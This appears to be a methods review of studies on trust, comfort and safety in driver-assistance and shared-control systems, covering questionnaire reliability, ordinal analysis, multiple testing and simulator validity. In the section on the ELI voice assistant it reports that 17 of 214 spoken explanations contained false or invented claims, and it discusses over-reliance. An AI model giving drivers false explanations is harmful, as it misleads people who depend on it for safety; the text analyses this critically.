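Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead had 21 people each take four routes, in counterbalanced order. Each of two journeys had one route planned to keep trust high and one that was the shortest. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones.

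Yu and colleagues conclude that the trust-aware routes did better, but they report no significance test for this difference of 0.21 points. Whether it is significant depends on how much the difference varied from person to person. With 21 people, the standard deviation of their individual differences would have to be below about 0.46 points. That is possible if nearly everyone's trust rose by a small amount, but not if some people's trust rose by a whole point and others' fell by as much. The within-subjects design gave the researchers the data to calculate this standard deviation, but they report only an average for each type of route.

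They also noticed that a person's trust was difficult to rebuild once it had been low for a long time. If so, a driver who lost trust on the first route was probably still distrustful on the other three. Counterbalancing spreads this effect over both kinds of route, which makes the comparison fairer but can also hide part of the difference the researchers were looking for.

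## Turning questionnaire answers into evidence

An average trust rating of 4.60 comes from people's reactions to a sentence that a researcher wrote, so it is less exact than a measured speed or distance. The wording, the scoring and the statistical test all affect what the average means.

In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers from four years of the main conference in human-robot interaction, a neighbouring field, and judged that only three had designed and tested their rating scales properly. The standard was strict, since a paper could fail for using too few statements or for not reporting whether the data met a test's assumptions. The reviewers admit they had not followed best practice in their own earlier work, and they do not claim any paper's conclusions are wrong.

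### Positive and negative statements

In the racing study, the two statements about comfort were "The driving experience felt smooth overall" and "There were times when the drive felt jerky". As with felt control, the researchers subtracted the second answer from 6 and averaged the result with the first, so a higher score means the drive felt smoother.

Researchers use such pairs mainly because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Schrum and colleagues describe a study in which 60% of people agreed with a positively worded question and 60% agreed with the negative version. If people had answered only from opinion, the two shares should not have added up to more than 100%. In the racing questionnaire, a driver who agrees with everything answers 4 and 4 and scores (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, the middle of the scale. With positive statements alone, the same driver would have scored 4. Pairing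 stops the habit from raising the average, but it does not recover the driver's real opinion.

Researchers can also use the pairs to look for careless answers, such as 5 to both statements, but this check is weak. Someone who ticks 3 every time looks consistent, and if someone answers at random, the two answers will be within one point of each other after reversal 52% of the time. A driver who answers 5 and 1 after a mediocre drive, just to be kind, also looks consistent.

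Drivers who answer honestly, however, can look careless. A drive can be smooth overall and still have jerky moments, so a driver may be accurate in giving 5 for "smooth" and 4 for "jerky". Reversing the 4 to a 2 and averaging the two answers gives 3.5, a score that mixes a judgement of the whole drive with a judgement of its worst moments. Schrum and colleagues report that negative statements reduce the effect of habitual agreement but may make a scale less valid, because they are often not true opposites and reversed wording confuses people. They don't recommend for or against using such statements.

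### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha is a number for how closely people's answers to several statements go together. For k statements,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1. For two statements with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of r, the separate variances add up to 2 and the total has a variance of 2 + 2r, so

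alpha = 2 × (1 − 2 / (2 + 2r)) = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.5, for instance, gives an alpha of 0.67, which is below the minimum of 0.70 that researchers usually want. Solving the formula for r gives r = alpha / (2 − alpha), which shows roughly how strongly the answers to each pair of statements in the racing study were correlated. The correlations are approximate because the formula assumes that answers to both statements vary equally widely.

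| Topic | Alpha | Implied correlation | How large a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.775 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Felt control | 0.716 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Satisfaction | 0.710 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Trust | 0.683 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence in driving safely | 0.673 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Understanding the assistant | 0.562 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Competence of the assistant | 0.540 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
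| Predictability of the assistant | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Oh and colleagues consider the ratings of comfort, control, satisfaction and confidence reliable enough to support their conclusions, but call the reliability of the predictability ratings poor. The two statements about predictability were "The AI Assistant's actions were predictable" and "The AI Assistant's actions surprised me at times". A driver who had learned that the LRSF always took over the brakes before the hairpin could have agreed with both, finding it predictable but still being startled each time.

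The 25 unassisted drivers may also have lowered this alpha, since someone without an assistant could reasonably disagree with both statements. Calculating alpha for the two filter groups alone would show how much the unassisted drivers affected it.

Random error usually hides differences, so the low alpha does not mean that the one significant result for predictability, between the LRSF group and the unassisted group, was a fluke. But the score averages two almost unrelated answers, so it is hard to tell whether drivers could not foresee the LRSF's actions or were only startled by them. Comparing the groups on each statement separately would be more informative. Oh and colleagues suggest that people trusted the LRSF less than the HCSF because they could not anticipate it. That explanation relies on the least reliable rating in the study, and the difference in trust between the two filters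 was not significant.

### How unreliable ratings shrink an effect

Random error does not systematically change the difference between two groups' averages, but it spreads out the scores within each group. The difference therefore looks smaller when researchers express it in standard deviations:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

The last column of the table uses alpha as a rough estimate of reliability. The number of drivers an experiment needs is proportional to 1 / reliability. To detect a true difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power, researchers would need about 63 drivers per group with a perfectly reliable scale, 88 with the felt-control scale and 360 with the predictability scale. The lack of a significant difference in predictability between the two filters is therefore almost no evidence that they were equally predictable.

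Errors in both ratings also weaken the correlation between them. If comfort and felt control had a true correlation of 0.50, the correlation measured with the racing questionnaire would be about 0.50 × √(0.775 × 0.716) = 0.37.

Asking more questions about a topic makes the score more reliable, because random errors partly cancel. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four statements per topic, but the racing study used two and the Delft study measured trust with one. If answers to four statements agreed as well as answers to the two on felt control, alpha would be about 0.83. Schrum and colleagues estimate that each statement takes two to three seconds, so doubling the number of statements in the racing study would have added less than a minute to each of the three questionnaires.

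Alpha also rises with the number of statements, even when they have little in common. With an average correlation of only 0.10, a questionnaire of 21 statements reaches 0.70. A high alpha means that answers are correlated, but it doesn't explain why. In the racing study, a skid could lower a driver's answers to both statements about control, which would raise alpha but make the scale a worse measure of how much the software interfered. Asking the same question twice in slightly different words would also produce a very high alpha without adding new information.

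Factor analysis is a better test of whether a set of statements measures one thing or several. It cannot do this for a single pair, which has only one correlation, but researchers could apply it to all 16 statements together.

Using an established scale saves researchers from writing their own, but some popular scales have little evidence behind them. The HRI Scale Database, a website by human-robot interaction researchers and cognitive scientists, collects many of the field's most cited scales and rates them on 13 aspects of how their developers built and tested them. It gives the General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale 100 out of 100 and the Godspeed Scale 23. A scale earns each point if its developers published some relevant information, so even a full score does not show that the scale works for drivers.

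### Pleasing the experimenter

Participants who guess what the researchers hope to find may give more favorable ratings. The drivers in the racing study were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own university and knew they might receive AI assistance, so many of them probably wanted the project to succeed.

Politeness did not stop the LRSF group from rating both control and smoothness lower after driving with the filter than before. It is also unlikely to explain why the HCSF scored better than the LRSF, since both groups had an assistant. It could have contributed more to the HCSF group's advantage over unassisted drivers, because many of those drivers probably realised that they had no assistant.

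Researchers can reduce the problem by having someone other than the designers run the sessions, collecting answers anonymously, and presenting every system as equally new. Ideally, the person running the session would not know which system was active, but that would have been difficult in the racing study because anyone watching the screen could have recognised the LRSF's abrupt corrections. Even anonymous participants can guess that a team testing an assistant wants it to do well.

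### One overall impression

A driver who enjoyed the race may rate control, smoothness and trust highly without thinking about each one separately. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It could explain why the HCSF group rated control, smoothness and satisfaction higher than the LRSF group did.

The unassisted group's answers suggest that a halo effect does not fully explain the ratings. These drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but they were significantly less satisfied and less confident than the HCSF group. If drivers had answered every question from one overall impression, the same group should have had the highest ratings on every topic.

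Researchers can also check correlations between topics. If answers about control correlated with answers about comfort as strongly as the two comfort statements correlated with each other (about 0.63), the questionnaire would not be separating control from comfort.

Randomizing the order of the statements for each driver keeps the same statement from always influencing the answer to the next, but it cannot remove an impression the driver formed before seeing the questionnaire. A general impression has less influence on answers about particular moments, such as the last time the assistant braked, but drivers may have forgotten the moment or never noticed it.

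### Remembering the end of the drive

People often judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose a driver would rate their control 4 during the first nine minutes of a session and 2 during a bad final minute. The average over the session is 3.8, but if the last minute makes up half of what the driver remembers, the rating they give afterwards will be 3.

The driving experiments provide only indirect evidence of this bias. The Graz experiment showed that trust can take minutes to recover, so a late failure can lower a final rating. However, its participants were reporting their current trust rather than remembering a whole drive. In the racing study, drivers answered immediately after each session, which left little time to forget but also kept the last few bends fresh in their minds.

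Memory for intense moments could also have affected the comparison between the filters. The LRSF intervened less often but more strongly, and a driver may remember one lost struggle over the steering better than dozens of small corrections. This would bias an estimate of how drivers felt on average, but what they remember may be more useful for predicting whether they will switch the system on again.

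Asking for ratings during the drive interrupts it, but the answers depend less on memory. Kohn and colleagues point out that infrequent ratings are poorly suited to measuring trust, which keeps changing as people use a system. Researchers can also end every drive with the same quiet stretch of road. This makes the endings more alike, but a memorable crash halfway through can still affect the ratings.

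### Whether researchers may average ratings

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning their order is known but the distances between them are not. A driver may readily raise a rating from 3 to 4 but save 5 for something exceptional. Averaging the ratings treats all the steps as equal.

The numbers assigned to questionnaire answers can determine the result of a statistical test. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists Should Use Brunner-Munzel's Instead of Mann-Whitney's U Test*, gives an example in which two groups of patients report how much they have improved. With the original numbering, the p-value is above 0.999. Changing the number for "no improvement" to 0, while leaving the other answers at 2, 3 and 4, lowers it to 0.005.

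Most researchers use tests that assume equal steps between ratings, sometimes perhaps without realising it. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) reviewed 94 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data made this assumption. Almost half of the 319 were "non-parametric" tests, which researchers often choose because they assume less. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, subtracts one rating in each pair from the other and ranks the differences, which are only comparable if the steps are equal.

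In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke argue that treating ratings as evenly spaced can produce false positives, hide real differences and reverse the order of two groups. They add that researchers have no sure way to detect these errors without dropping that assumption.

Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. de Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, simulated ratings from 14 populations and found that an ordinary t-test and a rank test had similar power except in a few extreme cases. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends treating ratings as continuous in factor analysis. Schrum and colleagues accept averages of several statements if the data meet the test's other assumptions, but advise against testing single statements at all. Liddell and Kruschke reject this compromise because,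 in their analysis, averaging unevenly spaced ratings does not make the spacing even.

The two sides partly disagree about what a test is for. If a filter has no effect, both groups' answers follow the same distribution, and a t-test will seldom give a false positive, however uneven the steps between answer options are. The false positives that worry the critics arise when two groups feel the same on average but one varies more. Comparing averages is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a filter changed anyone's answers, but a riskier way to decide which filter feels better or by how much.

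### When an ordinal model changes the conclusion

An ordinal model assumes that each driver has an underlying feeling on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the five possible answers. In an example by Syiem and Velloso, 10% of people answer 1 and another 15% answer 2. If the underlying feelings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below it, and the second is at −0.67, because 25% lies below it. In practice, the model estimates the cutpoints together with how far a filter shifts the feelings.

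The choice of method matters most when many answers are at one end of the scale and one group varies more than the other. Suppose two groups of 100 drivers rate their satisfaction with two filters as follows:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 50 | 4.48 |
| Filter B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 58 | 4.06 |

Filter A is significantly better in a t-test (p is about 0.004), but a rank test shows no significant difference (p is about 0.46). An ordinal model that allows one group to vary more than the other puts filter B ahead. If the cutpoints lie halfway between the numbers on the scale, the model estimates an average feeling of about 4.5 for A and 5.0 for B, because the scale stops at 5 and many of B's drivers might have answered higher. This last estimate is uncertain, and it assumes that feelings follow a bell curve past the top of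 the scale, where drivers couldn't report them.

For these data, looking at the whole table may be more useful than choosing the right average. Filter B got more top ratings, but 16 drivers gave it a 1 or a 2, and those drivers are probably the most likely to switch it off. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend first checking whether one group is ahead at every point on the scale. In one of their invented examples, students are sadder than Marines on average, yet 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students are always sad. Averages and ranks don't describe such a difference well, and neither does an ordinal model that only shifts one group's feelings up or down.

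Oh and colleagues used analysis of variance, which treats a fall from 5 to 4 as equal to a fall from 3 to 2. An ordinal analysis would be most likely to change their results if many drivers had answered near the top of the scale. A driver who gave the highest rating for control in the first session could not report more control in the second. When the two methods might give different results, researchers can run both and publish how many people gave each answer. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), an experiment on how people interact with artificial agents, takes the more cautious approach of treating its ratings as ordinal from the start, because the literature has not reached a consensus.

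### Eight ratings and three groups

Schrum and colleagues describe a study that tested whether people's star signs were related to more than 200 diagnoses. Leos were significantly more likely to go to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding, and Sagittarians with a broken upper arm. With that many tests, some results will be significant by chance.

The racing study had eight ratings and three groups, which allow 8 × 3 = 24 comparisons between pairs of groups. If the filters made no difference to any rating and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, the expected number of false positives would be 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

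Oh and colleagues reduced this risk by using Tukey's test, which keeps the chance of any false positive among the three comparisons for one rating at about 5%. The test does not correct for the number of ratings, so with eight of them, an average of 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 would still show a false difference. The chance of at least one would be about 34% if the ratings were independent. Ratings by the same person are usually related, which lowers that chance but makes several false positives at once more likely.

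The study found at least eight significant differences in the second session, spread over seven of the eight ratings. It is very unlikely that all of them are due to chance, though one or two could be. The tests of changes between sessions and of the recorded driving data create more opportunities for false positives.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For eight ratings, p would have to be below 0.00625, and researchers would need about 60% more drivers to keep the same power. Schrum and colleagues found that 11% of the papers they reviewed had tested several statements about one hypothesis without correction. When they applied the Bonferroni correction to those that reported p-values, on average 40% of a paper's results were no longer significant. Some of those effects may still be real, because the correction is conservative.

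Researchers can keep more statistical power by deciding in advance which ratings matter most. Oh and colleagues based their hypotheses on four topics (safety, control, comfort and satisfaction) and used the ratings of the assistant only for additional insight. Correcting for four ratings instead of eight would raise the significance threshold to 0.0125.

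## Whether feelings and behaviour agree

A driver may report feeling in control even when the simulator recorded them struggling with the steering wheel. To measure how closely ratings and recorded driving agree, researchers have to match each rating with the drive it describes. They also have to decide whether to compare different drivers or the same driver's better and worse drives.

### Linking ratings to recorded driving

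Researchers usually start with a table that has one row per trial. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a layout in which each row holds the participant's number, the trial number and the two measurements to compare. In a driving study, the measurements might be reaction time and a rating of felt control. The 24 drivers in the Delft study each completed eight assisted trials, giving 192 rows.

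Treating eight rows of data from one driver as if they came from eight different drivers can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, three drivers rate how in control they felt, from 1 to 10, after each of three trials.

| Driver | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 s, rating 5 | 0.8 s, rating 4 | 1.0 s, rating 3 | 0.8 s, rating 4 |
| B | 1.0 s, rating 7 | 1.2 s, rating 6 | 1.4 s, rating 5 | 1.2 s, rating 6 |
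| C | 1.4 s, rating 9 | 1.6 s, rating 8 | 1.8 s, rating 7 | 1.6 s, rating 8 |

Every driver felt less in control when they reacted more slowly, with ratings falling 5 points for each extra second of reaction time. But drivers who were slower on average gave higher average ratings, by 5 points per second. A straight line fitted to all nine data points, ignoring which driver each came from, rises by 3 points per second, even though each driver's own ratings fell. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that such reversals are more common than people think.

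Bakdash and Marusich use real data from 11 people who each did four blocks of a visual search task. People tended to be less accurate in their own slower blocks (a within-person correlation of −0.41). Slower people tended to be more accurate than faster people (0.59), although this was not significant with only 11 people. When Bakdash and Marusich deliberately treated the 44 blocks as if they came from 44 different people, they got a significant positive correlation. The negative within-person correlation between reaction time and accuracy means that people tended to be more accurate when they were faster, but Bakdash and Marusich describe it as people losing accuracy when they sped up.

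A mixed model allows for the repeated trials by giving each driver a separate baseline:

rating = a + b × reaction time + driver effect + error

The driver effect is high for people who give generous ratings, and b is the slope the researchers want to know. In the invented example, the model would give the correct within-driver slope of −5, because the points lie exactly on each driver's own line. Real data are noisier, so b mixes the slope within drivers with the slope across them.

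Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, simulated 100 people with 20 observations each to see how large this problem is. The true slope was 0.3 within people and 1 across them. The ordinary mixed model estimated a slope between 0.32 and 0.49, depending on the amount of noise. When they first subtracted each person's average from the predictor, a step called person-mean centring, the estimate was 0.30. In the invented table, centring would turn every driver's reaction times into −0.2, 0 and 0.2 seconds, removing the differences between drivers.

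Even a correctly estimated slope is an average, and some people may have a slope in the opposite direction. *On the importance of being clear about the level of analysis* reports individual slopes relating two scores linked to self-compassion in 211 people. The average slope was 0.16, but individual slopes ranged from −0.62 to 0.70. Researchers can let the slope vary between drivers, although eight trials per driver is not much data for estimating each driver's slope.

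### Shared and traded steering in Delft

In each assisted trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist. George and colleagues used a mixed model to compare shared and traded control across these trials. They predicted eight differences in behaviour between the two and found four.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 standard deviations shorter | below 0.001 |
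| Minimum time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations longer | 0.03 |
| Maximum steering torque | 0.57 standard deviations lower | below 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations higher | below 0.001 |

They found no significant difference in steering conflict, the number of steering reversals, jerk or distance from the automation's path.

The differences in reaction time and number of takeovers are hard to interpret because the researchers had to define both measures differently for the two systems. In shared control, a reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's, and each new conflict counted as a takeover. In traded control, both measures depended on the driver switching the automation off. The automation then stayed off for at least a second, which left fewer opportunities for another takeover.

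Time to collision had the same definition in both conditions, so it is better evidence that shared control was safer in this experiment. But its p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests.

Drivers also gave shared control higher ratings for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because they had made no predictions about them. Responsibility ratings did not differ significantly. On average, the system with the better driving results also had the better ratings, but this does not show that a driver's ratings followed their behaviour from one trial to the next.

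### Fifteen predicted links

To test that, the researchers predicted 15 links between a rating and a recorded behaviour:

| Rating | Expected to be higher with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions, less torque, fewer steering reversals, less jerk, longer time to collision | Higher with slower reactions (p = 0.014); no other significant link |
| The car understood my intentions | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Higher with less conflict (p = 0.001) |
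| I understood the car | Less conflict, fewer steering reversals | No significant link |
| We were working together | Less conflict, less torque, fewer steering reversals, fewer takeovers | No significant link |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, greater distance from the automation's path | No significant link |

Only the link between conflict and feeling understood confirmed a prediction. The researchers tested each of the 15 links at the usual 5% level. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/15, or about 0.0033. The p-value for the conflict result is below this threshold, but the one for the unexpected reaction-time result is not.

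Some doubts about the conflict result remain after the correction. The model assumed that conflict affected every driver's rating equally. If it did not, the p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence. The researchers also did not centre the measures on each driver's own average, so drivers with frequent conflict and generally low ratings may have contributed to the slope.

Differences between drivers probably contributed little to the result, which mostly reflects differences between each driver's own trials. If drivers differed from one another about as much as each driver's own trials did, in both conflict and ratings, then with eight trials per driver, only about 12% of the slope in a model with one behaviour would come from differences between drivers.

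Drivers' written answers help explain the link. They said that strong resistance at the wheel made them feel misunderstood, while a system that gave way easily seemed to understand them. The automation was actually following a recorded path and had no understanding of the drivers. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make people feel understood, even without software that adapts to them. This is useful for designers, but it also means that a high rating is not evidence that a system can recognise what the driver wants.

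### Why slower reactions went with more felt control

One explanation George and colleagues consider for the surprising result is that drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted later. They doubt this because drivers using shared control both reacted faster and rated their control higher, the opposite of what complacency would predict. But their model already allowed for the difference between the two systems, so the slope relating felt control to reaction time describes trials with the same kind of control, and complacency could still explain it.

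Their other explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may give drivers a stronger feeling of having acted. If so, higher steering torque might go with more felt control, but the researchers found almost no relation between the two (p = 0.67). This check is weak because they used the highest torque in the whole trial, which may not have occurred during that correction.

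Some failures may also have been less urgent than others, because the motorcyclist's position varied between trials. Drivers with more time could have reacted later and still felt in control. Researchers could test this by recording how much time remained when the driver reacted, as Mole and colleagues did. But the result is not statistically significant after correction, so it may be due to chance.

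### Why most links were missing

The study was small, so it may have missed real links among the 13 predictions without a significant result. Many measures also covered a whole trial of about 103 seconds. A driver might base a rating on two seconds near the motorcyclist, which have little effect on the trial's average conflict. George and colleagues suggest measuring conflict around particular events instead.

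Other fields have the same difficulty. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* points out that questionnaires usually cover a much longer period than a laboratory task, and that many tasks distinguish poorly between people because their designers wanted everyone to show the same effect. According to *Same same, but different*, behavioural measures depend on people's performance while questionnaires depend on their reflections on that performance, so we should not expect strong correlations between the two.

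Ratings tend to agree better with other ratings than with behaviour. In the simulator study by Bhalla and colleagues, people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with the trust they reported during the two drives (0.73 and 0.64). Part of this agreement may arise because someone who gives generous ratings on one form will probably do so on another.

### A car that talks to its driver

In *ELI*, Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026) measured safety, comfort, physiology and drivers' opinions of a conversational assistant in the same experiment. The assistant, also called ELI, uses a language model to turn what the driver says into one of a fixed set of requests, such as changing lanes, and the driving software decides whether the request is safe. The car can also propose a manoeuvre and explain it aloud. It then goes ahead unless the driver objects within three to five seconds.

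The researchers compared ELI with conventional, non-verbal takeover requests in a moving simulator. Each of the 28 participants drove one route with ELI and another with takeover requests, and the order of both routes and systems varied. Any comparison on a single route was therefore between two separate groups of 14.

| Result | ELI | Takeover requests |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to manual driving, urban route | 3, by 2 drivers | 28, by 8 drivers |
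| Switches to manual driving, route outside the city | 16, by 7 drivers | 34, by 13 drivers |
| Collisions, urban route | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions, route outside the city | 4 | 6 |

On the urban route, drivers with takeover requests also left their lane four times as often, and ELI kept a larger safety margin on both routes. Comfort was similar, although the car accelerated and braked slightly more smoothly with takeover requests on the route outside the city. Vasquez and colleagues report no significance tests for safety or comfort. If the two systems were equally safe, ten collisions would split six to four or more unevenly about 75% of the time.

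The researchers stress that all four collisions with ELI happened while the person was driving. They conclude that the automated system avoided collisions successfully, but handing over to the driver is also part of how the whole system works. On that route, there was one collision for every four switches to manual driving with ELI. With takeover requests, there was at most one for every five or six, assuming all six collisions happened in manual driving. These numbers are too small to show that taking over from ELI is more dangerous, but there is no sign in them that talking to the car prepared drivers better for taking control.

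Drivers appeared to be more physiologically aroused with ELI. Their skin conductance was higher, especially on the route outside the city, and the time between their heartbeats varied less. Vasquez and colleagues interpret this as engagement in the driving. However, drivers spoke to ELI about 18 times per session, and talking changes breathing, which affects heart rhythm. Delays may also have caused stress, since the system took about 1.5 seconds on average to process what a driver said. One participant said the delays sometimes made them feel insecure.

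Researchers also cannot assume that drivers' bodily responses will match the feelings they report. *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response*, a virtual-reality study of heights, found no correlation between how afraid people said they were and how their bodies responded.

Drivers answered four questions about whether they understood the system's state, found it predictable, thought it interpreted traffic logically and could follow its instructions and limits. ELI had the higher average on all four, but only the difference in predictability was significant (4.93 compared with 4.11, p = 0.022). That difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four questions, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

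### Whether ELI avoided over-reliance

Vasquez and colleagues also claim that ELI increased trust without causing over-reliance. They base this mainly on the higher arousal and written comments. Ten participants expressed confidence in ELI but acknowledged that it had limits or that they still needed to watch the road.

But the experiment did not directly measure over-reliance. Drivers let the time run out on 70.9% of proposed lane changes and 58.1% of proposed merges, and the car then went ahead. A silent driver may have checked the road and agreed, or may not have been paying attention. Drivers who did respond had a median response time of about a quarter of a second, which is too short to consider a proposal unless they had already heard it when timing began. The lower number of switches to manual driving is equally ambiguous, since drivers who rely too much on a system also take over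 less.

Some comments, however, suggest over-reliance. One participant said they would trust ELI more "even at stop signs and if I'm sleepy", and another said they would use it when tired. The researchers list these comments as evidence of comfort and perceived safety. They had asked participants how they would use the system when distracted, which may have encouraged such answers, but the system needs supervision, so planning to use it while sleepy is close to over-reliance.

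A better test would compare how often drivers object to good and bad proposals. If they stay silent equally often for both, they are not supervising the car. ELI also provided an opportunity for such a test, because 17 of its 214 spoken explanations contained something false or invented, such as a claim that a nearby vehicle was blocking a lane change. Checking whether drivers noticed these errors would show whether the explanations helped them judge the system or only made it sound convincing.

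### Feeling safe without being safer

Ratings and safety diverged more clearly in a computer navigation experiment. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 beginners steer a virtual robot around obstacles with a keyboard. Everyone did 20 trials without help and 20 with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant, HO+APF, estimated the user's goal and pushed the robot away from obstacles. The other, RT-V2, predicted several possible paths and combined its predictions with the user's commands.

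| Method | Collisions | Unfinished trials | Felt safety compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.4% | 0.0% | |
| HO+APF | 5.8% | 0.0% | Significantly lower (p = 0.0019) |
| RT-V2 | 0.0% | 2.7% | No significant difference reported |

HO+APF had nearly the same collision rate as driving without help, but people felt much less safe with it. Song and colleagues suggest that this was because people could not anticipate what it would do. RT-V2 prevented every collision, yet people did not report feeling significantly safer with it than without help.

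People also had little opportunity to notice how safe each method was. Without help, an average participant had about one collision in 20 trials (5.4%), compared with none with RT-V2. They had far more experience of how the robot responded to their commands. The results compare averages for three methods, so they do not show whether the people who collided most felt least safe. Even so, ratings of felt safety cannot replace collision counts.

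### Reporting outcomes that conflict

When a system does well on one outcome and badly on another, the simplest solution is to report each outcome separately, as Song and colleagues did. Readers can then see what each system does and how certain each result is, but they have to decide for themselves which system is better. Suppose an experiment compares three systems:

| System | Failures per hour | Felt control (1 to 5) |
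|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 3.8 |

A trade-off plot puts failures on one axis and felt control on the other, with a point for each system. Here it shows that B is better than C on both outcomes, so nobody should choose C on these figures. Neither A nor B is better on both, since A has two fewer failures per hour than B but scores one point lower on felt control. Researchers should also draw the uncertainty around each point, since random variation between small groups can look like a trade-off.

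A plot with two axes has no room for comfort or trust. Vasquez and colleagues instead used a radar chart, which arranges seven measures like the spokes of a wheel and joins each system's results into a shape. Four of the measures concerned comfort and three concerned safety, so judging the systems by the size of their shapes gives comfort slightly more weight, although nobody decided that it matters more. The size of each shape also depends on the order of the spokes.

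A single weighted score does produce a winner. Researchers first rescale each outcome from 0 for the worst system to 1 for the best, and then calculate

score = w × safety + (1 − w) × felt control

where w is the weight given to safety. In the example, A scores 1 for safety and 0 for control, while B scores 0.33 for safety and 1 for control. With equal weights, B wins by 0.67 to 0.50. If safety gets 70% of the weight, A wins by 0.70 to 0.53. The winner changes when w passes 0.6, and nothing in the data can tell researchers which side of 0.6 is right. The equal weights that Oh and colleagues used to choose γ were also a value judgement.

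Rescaling also makes a system's scores depend on which other systems are in the comparison. At w = 0.55, B beats A by 0.63 to 0.55. If the researchers leave out C, B becomes the least safe system and its safety score falls from 0.33 to 0. A then wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although neither system has changed. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example by counting ten failures per hour as 0 and none as 1.

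If researchers use a single score, they should also report how far the weights can change before another system scores highest. In the navigation experiment, for example, the success rate (97.3% with RT-V2 and 94.6% without help) counts a collision and an unfinished trial as equally bad. RT-V2 replaced a 5.4% chance of a collision with a 2.7% chance of not reaching the goal, partly because it sometimes overrode the user's commands. It is therefore better unless failing to arrive is more than twice as bad as a collision, which could be true for a wheelchair user who would rather bump into a table than be stuck in a room.

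## What a short simulator drive says about the road

The system that scores best in a simulator may not be the best on the road, where crashes injure people, drivers feel the car swerve and owners use the same car for years. Some researchers therefore test the simulators by having people do the same task in a simulator and in a real car.

### Size or direction

A simulator has absolute validity if its measurements match those from the road. It has relative validity if the measurements differ but a change in conditions affects them similarly in both places, which in practice often means in the same direction. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of an experiment in which sober and drunk people drive both a simulator and a real car. Their speeds may differ between the two, but the simulator has relative validity if alcohol affects speed similarly in both.

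The following invented figures show lane departures per hour.

| | Without assistance | With assistance | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 4 | 2 | |
| Simulator A | 4 | 2 | Absolute |
| Simulator B | 9 | 6 | Relative |
| Simulator C | 4 | 5 | Neither |

Simulator B correctly shows that the assistance helps, which is enough to choose the safer of two systems. To decide whether the extra safety is worth some loss of felt control, researchers need to know how many departures the system prevents on the road. Simulator B overestimates this number, giving three per hour instead of two.

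### What the comparisons find

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated and on-road driving. The simulators had absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and neither in about a third. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

The evidence that simulators reflect road behaviour is strongest for ordinary driving. The review chapter *Simulator Validity* concludes that simulators are valid for measuring speed, lane position and when drivers start to brake, although they approximate road behaviour rather than reproduce it exactly.

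Average performance in a simulator can match average performance on the road even if simulator results are a poor way to distinguish good drivers from bad ones. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers drove two simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. Their results in the two simulators largely agreed but had little relation to their errors on the road.

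Hazards are harder to reproduce. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) had 28 people drive a real car round a test track and, a few weeks later, a moving simulator of the same car and track. Another 13 people drove only the simulator. Everyone had to hold a set speed, and twice a one-metre-wide gym ball suddenly rolled across the road in front of them.

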